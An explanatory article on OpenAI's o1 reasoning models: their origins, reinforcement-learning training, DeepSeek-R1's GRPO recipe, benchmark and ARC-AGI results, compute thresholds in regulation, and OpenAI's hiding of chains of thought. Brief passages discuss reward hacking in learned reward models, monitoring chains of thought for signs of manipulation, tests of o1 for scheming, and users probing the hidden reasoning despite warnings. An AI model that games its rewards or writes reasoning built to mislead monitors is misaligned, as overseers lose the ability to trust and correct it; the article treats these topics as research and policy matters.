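# OpenAI's o1 and the turn to reasoning models, September–December 2024

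## What o1 was, how it emerged and how such models are trained

OpenAI o1 is a large language model from OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. An early version, o1-preview, came out on September 12, 2024, and the full o1 followed on December 5. Like other language models, it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Unlike GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, o1 answered only after writing out a long stretch of working, which could take from a few seconds to several minutes. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make that working effective. Such systems are usually called reasoning models. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on the day o1-preview came out that "reasoning" has no robust definition for language models, though he thought it an adequate label for what OpenAI was attempting (Willison 2024, *Notes on OpenAI's new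 o1 chain-of-thought models*).

### From predicting text to practising on problems

The first and largest stage of building a language model is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. Developers then prepare the model for use in a group of steps called post-training. For instance, they train it on examples of good answers or have people rate its answers.

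In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, a person or a program scores the results, and training makes the model more likely to repeat high-scoring behaviour. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined this with a search through possible moves that took about 30 seconds a turn. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview from after o1's launch, Brown recalled that AlphaGo was noticeably worse than the best humans if it had to move at once. The computing a system does while it answers, rather than while it trains, is called test-time compute. AlphaGo's search method did not work even for poker, Brown's earlier field, and he wanted a way to use more time that would work in any subject.

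For language models that way was the chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards its answer. Giambattista Parascandolo, another of the o1 researchers, showed early examples in OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a talk recorded that October. In 2021 he had asked GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, for the total weight of potatoes sold by a shop that sells 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilograms a bag. GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When he told it to think first, without retraining it, it worked out 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and reached the correct total of 322. The written steps help because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computing per token and takes everything written so far as input for the next one. Writing more gives the model more computing and lets it record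 intermediate results for later use.

Parascandolo said that chains of thought produced by prompting alone were not robust and could not run for long, and that examples to learn from were scarce because people rarely write down their inner monologue. His colleague Ahmed El-Kishky added that a prompt gives no real control over how the model thinks. The team therefore used reinforcement learning to have the model develop its own way of working. GPT-4o could also write out steps on request, but o1 did so unprompted, at much greater length, and after training directed at the chain of thought itself.

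Extra thinking time does not help with every question. Brown's example was that someone who does not know the capital of Bhutan will not work it out by thinking for two years. A Sudoku puzzle, by contrast, is hard to solve but easy to check, so someone with enough time can keep trying solutions until they recognise the right one. This difference also matters for training, because scoring an answer requires checking it.

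### Q* and Strawberry

The project first became public during a crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) linked the dismissal to a letter in which, according to two unnamed sources, staff researchers had warned the board of a powerful discovery. One source said that a project named Q* (pronounced "Q star") could solve certain maths problems at the level of grade-school pupils, given vast computing resources. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the claims about Q*. The newsletter Platformer, in *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, said that the board had never received such a letter about Q*.

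Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'*, published on July 12, 2024, gave the project's new name and more detail, citing an internal document and unnamed sources. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* discussed this alongside a Bloomberg report on OpenAI's five internal levels of AI, the second of which was "reasoners", above chatbots. The company's leaders had told staff they were close to reaching that second level. In August, The Information reported that researchers hoped to launch Strawberry as soon as the fall, possibly within ChatGPT, and that it could solve maths problems it had not seen before.

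Much of this proved correct. OpenAI released o1-preview in ChatGPT in September, and Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, gave its internal name as Strawberry. OpenAI seemed to allude to the rumour in one of its launch examples, a cipher that decodes to a sentence about the three Rs in "strawberry". Reuters' sources had described a specialised form of post-training, which OpenAI's own account of o1 confirms.

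One of the sources likened Strawberry to the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, a 2022 method from Stanford. In STaR, a model writes out reasoning for many questions, and the developers keep the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, train the model on it, and repeat the process. This resembles reinforcement learning on chains of thought, since both make successful reasoning more common. But OpenAI never confirmed a connection between Strawberry and STaR, and Noah Goodman, the STaR co-creator whom Reuters interviewed, had no knowledge of Strawberry.

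According to the internal document, OpenAI also wanted models that could plan ahead and browse the web on their own to carry out "deep research", with the help of a "computer-using agent". But o1-preview could not browse the web. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025 and its deep research product in February 2025.

### The releases, September to December 2024

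*Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (OpenAI, 2024) presented two models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The latter was smaller, faster and 80% cheaper, and it was good at coding but had limited general knowledge. Paying ChatGPT users could at first send o1-preview 30 messages a week, a limit OpenAI raised to 50 within days. Users could not give o1-preview files or images, and OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o would be more capable for many common uses in the near term. Developers paid $15 per million tokens of input and $60 per million of output, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Willison pointed out that the chain of thought counted as output, even though OpenAI did not let users see it.

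The September announcement also included scores for a stronger model still in development, which OpenAI later released as o1. The headline figures came from that model, so anyone who used the product that autumn was using a weaker one.

OpenAI released the full o1 on December 5 in a livestream, which Metz (2024) covered for Bloomberg in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*. The same day, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pro, a $200-a-month subscription. In *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*, the company promised subscribers unlimited use of o1 and access to o1 pro mode, a version that uses more computing on hard questions and takes long enough to answer that ChatGPT displays a progress bar. o1 accepted images, which o1-preview had not. *Higher Reasoning*, also from DeepLearning.AI, noted that developers had to wait for access through the API, the interface that outside software uses to call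 a model. On December 20, OpenAI announced o3, the next model in the series, with record scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles. It released o3 to the public in April 2025.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

The fullest official account, OpenAI's research post *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 12, 2024), covers training in a few sentences. According to the post, a large-scale, data-efficient reinforcement learning algorithm teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively. The model learns to recognise and correct its mistakes, break tricky steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one fails. OpenAI also reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer, and that the limits on scaling this approach differ substantially from those on pre-training.

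The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, December 5, 2024), the report on safety tests that OpenAI published with the model, also lists the sources of its training data. These were public datasets, including scientific literature and unspecified "reasoning data"; non-public material from partners, such as paywalled content and specialised archives; and datasets that OpenAI built itself. The list covers pre-training and does not identify the problems the model practised on during reinforcement learning. Jerry Tworek, a research lead at OpenAI, told a reporter at launch that o1 was trained with a completely new optimisation algorithm and a new dataset tailored to it, but he described neither.

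OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the practice problems, the size of the model or the amount of computing used. It also withheld the rule that turns a chain of thought into a score, which is probably the most interesting omission. Metz recalled on launch day that the company had published work in May 2023 on rewarding a model for each correct step of a maths solution, not just for an accurate final answer. OpenAI did not say whether o1's training scored the steps, the answers or both.

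OpenAI's researchers said more about o1's history than about how it worked. When interviewers from Sequoia Capital asked how it worked, Ilge Akkaya answered in general terms that reinforcement learning had trained it to think. Hunter Lightman, who had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI on mathematics, said he was convinced when a newly trained model outscored every specialised maths system the team had built. Its chains of thought were also different. When the model got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong, took a step back and looked for another path. Lightman had not expected such backtracking from a system that only predicts one token after another. Brown said he became convinced at about the same time, after years of research, much of which had not worked.

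Four months after launch, OpenAI had added little to its official description of the training. In the *o3-mini System Card* of January 31, OpenAI (2025) again wrote that it trained the series with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain of thought.

### Why other developers followed

OpenAI was offering a new way to improve models just as the old one seemed to be producing smaller gains. Since GPT-3, much of the progress had come from pre-training larger models on more text. In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Much of this reporting relied on unnamed employees, and Altman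 publicly denied that there was a wall. The reports also described shrinking returns from pre-training rather than a complete failure. Every reasoning model still starts from a pre-trained one, but shrinking returns on very expensive training runs are reason enough for a company to look for other methods.

Rivals released their own reasoning models within weeks. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview on November 20, Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview about a week later, and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on December 19. Willison had expected this on the day o1-preview appeared. The idea may have been easy to reproduce once people knew that it worked, or several laboratories may already have been close, since Reuters had mentioned in July that Google, Meta and Microsoft were experimenting with ways to improve reasoning.

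### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model and posted *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the first detailed public training recipe from a rival of OpenAI. The work appeared in Nature that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI is not known to have used the same recipe.

Its simplest form produced a model named R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and went straight to reinforcement learning, without first showing it any worked solutions. One round goes like this:

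1. Pick a question whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem with a single numerical result or a programming task with test cases. Instruct the model to write its reasoning first, between markers, and then its answer.
2. Sample a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16. The answers differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities.
3. Score each one. An answer earns an accuracy reward if the result is right and a format reward if the reasoning stands between the markers.
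4. Compare each score with the rest of the group.
5. Adjust the model so that answers above the group's average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

The comparison in step 4 gives every answer a number, its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, with equal weight. If only one of the four were correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer would get an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly. If all four are right or all four are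 wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, so the useful questions are those it gets right only some of the time.

The name of this algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The older standard method trains a second model to estimate what score to expect, and here the group average does that job more cheaply. Two safeguards keep any single update from going too far. For each answer the algorithm takes the ratio ρ of its probability under the updated model to its probability under the old one, and with A as the advantage it tries to increase

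min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds ρ within a band around 1, so that an answer already well above its old probability earns nothing more by rising further. A small penalty also grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy, which DeepSeek renewed every 400 steps.

The reward depends on the outcome and the format, not the reasoning in between. In 2023, OpenAI had instead rewarded individual reasoning steps. When a chain of thought contains a mistake but corrects it and reaches the right answer, all of it gets the same positive advantage, including the mistake. This may partly explain why backtracking becomes more common during training.

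R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, sampling 512 answers to 32 questions at each step, or about 5.3 million answers in all. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer. Guo and colleagues attribute this only to the model's own adaptation, which slightly overstates the case, because both length and performance jumped at step 8,200, when they doubled the maximum length of an answer. They also describe an "aha moment", when the word "wait" suddenly became frequent and an intermediate version of the model broke off a solution to go over it again. This sounds much like what Lightman saw at OpenAI. Reinforcement learning may not have created the habit from nothing. Guo and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning,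 which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing can bring out.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the finished R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, and next trained the model on a selection of its own best answers mixed with other material. A last round of reinforcement learning added learned reward models, which score answers for helpfulness and safety where no rule can. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), adding these reward models is feasible only once the earlier stages have made the reasoning solid.

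Training on the readable examples lowered the AIME score from 77.9% to 59.0%, and the next round of reinforcement learning raised it to 74.0%. The finished model scored 79.8%, only slightly above R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, the score rose from 24.7 to 87.6. The model's mathematical ability came from practice on problems with automatically checked answers, and the later stages mostly made it more pleasant to use.

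The method's main limit is this dependence on a checker, because no program can reliably mark work such as an essay. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because such models are prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Even in the final round, they used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. Performance on software engineering improved little because the tests took so long to run that DeepSeek did not apply the method there at scale.

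It remains unclear how closely o1's training resembles any of this. OpenAI and DeepSeek both describe reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, and both saw backtracking emerge from it, but OpenAI could have got the same result using rewards for single steps, learned scoring models or human-written chains. In the weeks after R1's release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI and crypto czar, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation, that is, had trained its model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) noted that he did not detail the evidence. If he was right, some of R1's skill came from OpenAI, but this would not show that the two models were trained the same way, because a model's outputs do not reveal the algorithm that trained it.

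## Spending more computing on each answer: o1's exam scores and o3's ARC-AGI results

OpenAI's launch post for o1 contained two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, the mathematics contest that DeepSeek later used to test R1. In one chart, accuracy rises as OpenAI spends more computing on reinforcement learning. In the other, it rises as the trained model uses more test-time compute on each question. Both compute axes are logarithmic, so a step to the right multiplies the compute by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. The points lie close to a straight line, which means that roughly

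accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where a is the accuracy at one unit of compute and b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase. If b were 20, going from 40% to 60% would take ten times the compute, and going on to 80% would take a hundred times the original amount. The line has to flatten eventually, because no score can pass 100%. OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axes, so outsiders could not tell what any of the scores had cost.

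### o1's scores, and how many attempts they took

The AIME has 15 questions, each with a whole number as its answer. With one attempt per question, o1 averaged 11.1 correct answers, or 74%. OpenAI then had it answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the average to 12.5, or 83%. Voting works when the correct answer appears more often than any single wrong one, so it cannot help when the model usually makes the same mistake. Finally, OpenAI generated 1,000 solutions per question and used a learned scoring function to choose among them, which raised the average to 13.9, or 93%. This method can select a correct answer that appears only rarely, provided the function scores it highest.

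OpenAI's claim that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the United States rests on the 13.9. Nobody using ChatGPT that autumn got a thousand attempts and a scorer. They got one answer from o1-preview, which scored 44.6%, or between six and seven questions out of 15. That was still far better than GPT-4o. OpenAI's own results for the three models, in per cent correct except for Codeforces, were:

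| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, vote of 64 | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science), one attempt | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| – physics questions only | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| – biology questions only | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |
| Codeforces (programming), percentile among human competitors | 11 | 62 | 89 |

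GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer them and found that o1 did better, though it said this did not make o1 more capable than someone with a PhD in all respects. o1 scored 33 points higher than GPT-4o in physics but fewer than 8 points higher in biology, perhaps because physics questions more often need a long calculation, while biology questions more often depend on knowing a fact. When OpenAI had people compare anonymous answers, they preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not in some writing tasks.

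OpenAI tested a version of o1 with extra programming training on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Like the human contestants, it was allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and selected 50 using test cases and a learned scorer. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. Choosing the 50 at random would have given 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362 without any selection, above the gold-medal threshold. The model could evidently write much better solutions than it could reliably pick out.

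### o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1

Three months later OpenAI used repeated attempts on a much larger scale. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are easy for most people but were very hard for language models. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and o1 scored about 32% at best.

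The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation tested o3-preview on 100 unpublished tasks and reported the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). At OpenAI's direction, it ran the test twice, with a different number of samples (separate attempts at the same task) each time.

| | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens, all 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
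| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |

In the larger run, the model used the extra compute to make more attempts, not to think longer about each one. It averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, using 33.5 million tokens over 600 attempts in the smaller run and 5.7 billion over 102,400 in the larger. ARC Prize put the larger run's compute at 172 times the smaller run's. The share of unsolved tasks fell from 24.3% to 12.5%, or roughly by half, which is about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. The time per task grew only about tenfold, presumably because many attempts ran at once.

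The dollar figures are estimates based on retail prices, not OpenAI's actual costs, and ARC Prize has revised them more than once. At o1-preview's price of $60 per million output tokens, the two runs would have cost about $20 and $3,400 per task. The second figure is close to the estimate of about $3,000 that circulated in early 2025. In March 2025 ARC Prize recalculated the costs using the price of o1-pro, a more expensive model, and in December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million, which gives the current $26 and $4,560. The number of tokens stayed the same. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. It now requires a cost figure with every result, and its *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task.

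### What Chollet concluded, and the caveats

Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's account of the test, called the result a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of small programs learned from human text, from which it retrieves and applies one that fits the prompt. This works well for familiar tasks, but a new puzzle requires combining known pieces into a new program. Making the GPT models larger had hardly raised their ARC scores, which stayed well below the roughly 50% achieved years earlier by trying large numbers of possible programs. Chollet therefore concluded that o3 worked in a fundamentally different way. He suggested that it searches through possible chains of thought while answering, with another model judging which are promising, somewhat as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero searches through moves.

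Chollet made clear that he was guessing at how o3 worked. The token counts fit a simple procedure in which the model writes independent chains of thought and some rule picks an answer, but a search could also take place within each chain. He also believed that o3 relied on chains of thought labelled by human experts. Whether or not OpenAI used them, DeepSeek showed a month later with R1-Zero that a model can learn to reason at length without them.

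He did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a person. It still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score under 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, even with a great deal of compute, and a smart person to score over 95%. ARC-AGI-1 was also becoming less useful as a test. A large combination of specialised programs from a public competition, which used little compute, could already solve 81% of another private set of its tasks, so a high score did not require general reasoning ability.

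The models' training also differed. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, which would be about 300 of 400 puzzles, but o1 had not had this preparation. Training on these puzzles was legitimate because, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, they exist to teach the format and the basic knowledge that the test requires. But ARC Prize had no version of o3 that hadn't been trained on them, so it is unknown how much of the jump from 32% to 87.5% came from a better model, how much from practice on similar puzzles and how much from a far larger budget.

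OpenAI also announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored below 2%. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI, the research group that made the benchmark, disclosed this publicly only around the time of the announcement.

### The released o3 and the later puzzles

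The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from o3-preview, as the company confirmed to ARC Prize, and it scored much lower than o3-preview had in December. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, and no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at either. At the high setting it failed to complete many tasks, The Decoder reported. ARC Prize left those partial results off its leaderboard because the model tended to finish the easier tasks, which would have inflated the score. The released o3 still clearly outscored o1 on ARC-AGI-1.

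On December 4, 2026, the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The best scored 91.25%, against 24.03% for the previous year's winner. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the static grids with small interactive games that have no stated rules or goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it for $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September. The later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, though only with a special test setup. Such setups can greatly affect scores on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tripling an earlier model's score by letting it keep its previous reasoning and condense a long history.

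### Was it progress or spending?

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known case against being too impressed by the 2024 results in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025). Logarithmic scales usually appear on the vertical axis, where they make explosive growth look modest. OpenAI put one on the horizontal axis, where it made a very steep rise in computing look like steady progress. Ord noted that an exponential rise in computing is typical of brute force, which means repeating a basic method many times. He compared o1's chart with the 2024 study *Large Language Monkeys*, which ran ordinary models up to thousands of times per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Its results also formed nearly straight lines on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, since OpenAI would hardly have spent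 so long developing it otherwise, but he found little evidence for this in the chart.

Ord raised a similar problem with the ARC-AGI results, because nobody had published o1 and o3 scores at equal spending. The cheaper o3-preview run used more than ten times the compute of o1's low setting, and the expensive run used more than a thousand times as much. Ord used a rough estimate that algorithms need about a third as much compute each year, while computing gets 1.4 times cheaper. Together these cut costs about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold reduction takes about five years. On this view, OpenAI had shown what would be affordable around 2030, rather than three months of progress.

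This argument is much stronger for the 1,024-sample run than for the six-sample run, which scored 75.7% at perhaps four or five times what a person would charge. The six-sample run therefore covered most of the gap between o1's 32% and o3-preview's 87.5% at a high but not absurd price. However, o3-preview had special training, and o1 never got the same budget. Ord himself thought that o3 had probably improved on o1 at a given cost, but that the public data were only weak evidence of it.

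The usual reply to complaints about cost is that prices fall. Chollet expected the cost of a given score to drop dramatically within months and years, and Ord agreed that it would fall but expected this to take longer. His best guess was that AI systems would beat o3-preview's top score at human-level cost in less than six years. The 2026 competition suggests that even this was cautious, since the prize was meant for efficient open-source programs and four teams passed 85% on a harder set of puzzles in under two years. But those systems were built for the competition, so their scores are weak evidence about the price of a general model. Lower prices also don't change the logarithmic relationship between compute and scores. If everything becomes ten times cheaper, the whole curve moves to the left, but each further gain still requires multiplying the compute. Ord would have been more impressed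 by a steeper curve or a higher ceiling. As an example, he cited the evaluation group METR's test of machine-learning research tasks, in which people gained much more from extra time than the models, including o1-preview, did.

Epoch AI approached the question from the training side in 2025. It asked how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, and calculated this in three steps:

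1. Fit an S-shaped curve, f, that relates the pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on a test.
2. Take the reasoning model's score and read off the compute at which f reaches it.
3. Divide that by the compute actually used for the ordinary model.

The "compute-equivalent gain" is the pre-training compute predicted to reach o1's score, divided by GPT-4o's pre-training compute. On GPQA Diamond it was about nine. OpenAI probably used less than 20% more training compute to get a result that might otherwise have taken a pre-training run nine times as large. A similar comparison of two Anthropic Claude models gave a central estimate of about ten, with a range from 1 to 100. In that comparison, reasoning training and longer thinking seemed to contribute about equally.

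The range is wide because few data points were available, test questions may have leaked into training data, and nobody outside the companies knows for certain which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement, and Epoch warned that benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers, which suit reasoning models best. Its estimate does not really contradict Ord's argument, because the ninefold saving in training is partly offset by the extra computing needed for each answer. In the Claude comparison, extended thinking multiplied the output by 10 to 20. This trade-off may be poor for a model that answers billions of questions, but it is excellent for a few very hard ones.

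Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 support the view that the gain did not come from pre-training. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the figures, lists the same loss for GPT-4o and o1, about 0.904, but gives GPT-4o 127 points and o1 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that relied on larger pre-training, had a much lower loss of 0.876 but only 137 points. On this index, then, reasoning added more to GPT-4o's score than larger pre-training did. However, the index does not hold test-time compute equal, so Ord's objection also applies to it.

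### Rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act places additional duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶, as did a Biden administration executive order that has since been rescinded. Such a threshold is easy to apply and spares most developers, but it depends on training compute being a good guide to what a model can do.

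Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that test-time compute makes training compute a worse guide to a model's capabilities. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times the usual compute per answer and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. Its developer would stay far below both thresholds. Few people could afford this for every question, but someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon might need only a few good answers. Monitoring large data centres would also become less effective, because a company can answer questions from many sites, whereas training benefits from having the chips in one place.

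Ord thinks regulators should keep the thresholds. Extra test-time compute often stops helping after a while, and models with a lot of training compute benefit from it too, so the most capable systems will probably still exceed them. He suggests letting models think at length during tests. Regulators could also set a lower threshold for models with reasoning training, though this would make the rules more complicated, or rely more on measured capabilities. He notes that the EU's existing law allows this last option, but California's SB 53 does not.

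OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. He also stated that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the state of the art. The operation count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user replied there that the largest Claude models could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covered only "most" models.

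This confirms Ord's worry that a 10²⁶ threshold can miss very capable models, but it does not necessarily confirm his explanation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms in general, and longer thinking is only one possible part of that. He said Anthropic had been recommending a lower threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently.

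## Why OpenAI hid the model's reasoning, and the dispute over it

Most of the extra computing o1 used to answer a prompt produced text that users never saw. ChatGPT users could open a summary of the chain of thought, written by a separate model. In a crossword example that Willison relayed, the summary mentioned a mismatch between the first letters of two entries and a plan to try "CONS" in place of "LIES". Developers using o1-preview through the API got no summary, but they paid for the hidden text as "reasoning tokens". OpenAI advised them to allow about 25,000 of these tokens, worth $1.50, for a suitable prompt.

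OpenAI published o1-preview's chains of thought for several example problems, so outsiders had some idea of what the raw text looked like. The summaries were a poor substitute. OpenAI had trained the summariser to avoid content that its policies forbid, and in tests with harmful requests, only 0.06% of cases had forbidden content in the summary that was not in the answer. But this training may also make the summariser leave out the passages a suspicious user would want to read. In *OpenAI o1*, a LessWrong discussion that began with the launch, someone who had played chess against o1-preview described its hidden thoughts as ungrammatical German full of nonsense. Others pointed out that this text was the summary, and they could not tell whether the model had worked in German or the summariser had translated it.

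OpenAI soon began warning users who tried to uncover the model's hidden reasoning. According to Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024), some users received a warning after writing the phrase "reasoning trace". One of them, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, had asked o1-mini not to tell him anything about its reasoning trace. Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, quoted emails in which OpenAI accused users of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and threatened to cut off their access to the model. Some users thought the word "reasoning" alone had triggered the warning. In *New reasoning models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user told others to expect a block, and possibly such an email, if they tried to uncover the reasoning. Neither Business Insider nor Landymore reported an actual ban.

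### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI explained the decision in two paragraphs of its launch post. The safety argument goes like this:

1. If a chain of thought is faithful (it reflects how the model reached its answer) and legible, OpenAI can check it for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user.
2. This works only if the model can write freely. OpenAI therefore cannot train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please users.
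3. Without that training, the text may contain things that OpenAI does not want to show.
4. OpenAI therefore keeps the text from users.

OpenAI also listed user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons, without explaining either. It acknowledged the decision had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas in its answer.

The need for monitoring is a reason to leave the chain of thought untrained, but not to hide it, because a monitor can read text that users can read too. The case for hiding it depends on OpenAI's unwillingness to show people unfiltered text. OpenAI had less restrictive options, such as putting the text behind a warning or offering it only to developers and safety researchers. Even Apollo Research, which tested o1 for scheming, did not have access to the chain of thought.

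A better argument for secrecy, which OpenAI did not spell out, is that if the public can read a model's reasoning, people will complain about offensive or embarrassing passages. The developer will then be tempted to train the model not to write them, which would make the reasoning unreliable for monitoring. Keeping the reasoning private removes much of that temptation, but outsiders then have to take the developer's word that it hasn't trained the model this way.

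DeepSeek soon showed its models' reasoning, so hiding reasoning was clearly a choice. But DeepSeek had also trained R1 to write readably in one language, which is close to the kind of polishing that OpenAI wanted to avoid. Google and Anthropic at first showed raw reasoning too, but both switched to summaries in May 2025. OpenAI kept its summaries, which it had made more detailed that February. Anyone who runs one of DeepSeek's freely downloadable models can still read its full reasoning.

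Competition explains the secrecy most directly. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies training models on reasoning it had paid to develop. The fear was realistic, since DeepSeek later improved much smaller models by training them on R1's reasoning. Several people on LessWrong suspected the same motive, and one passed on a suggestion that the safety argument was mostly a smokescreen. They had no inside information, and OpenAI had named the commercial motive itself. The safety argument may well have been sincere, but it does not justify the decision on its own.

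### Objections and praise

Willison builds software on language models, and when a complex prompt gives a strange result, he wants to know how the model arrived at it. He wrote that interpretability and transparency were everything to him, and that the policy felt like "a big step backwards". Landymore added that secrecy leaves OpenAI with more of the responsibility for making the model safe and causes problems for red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses.

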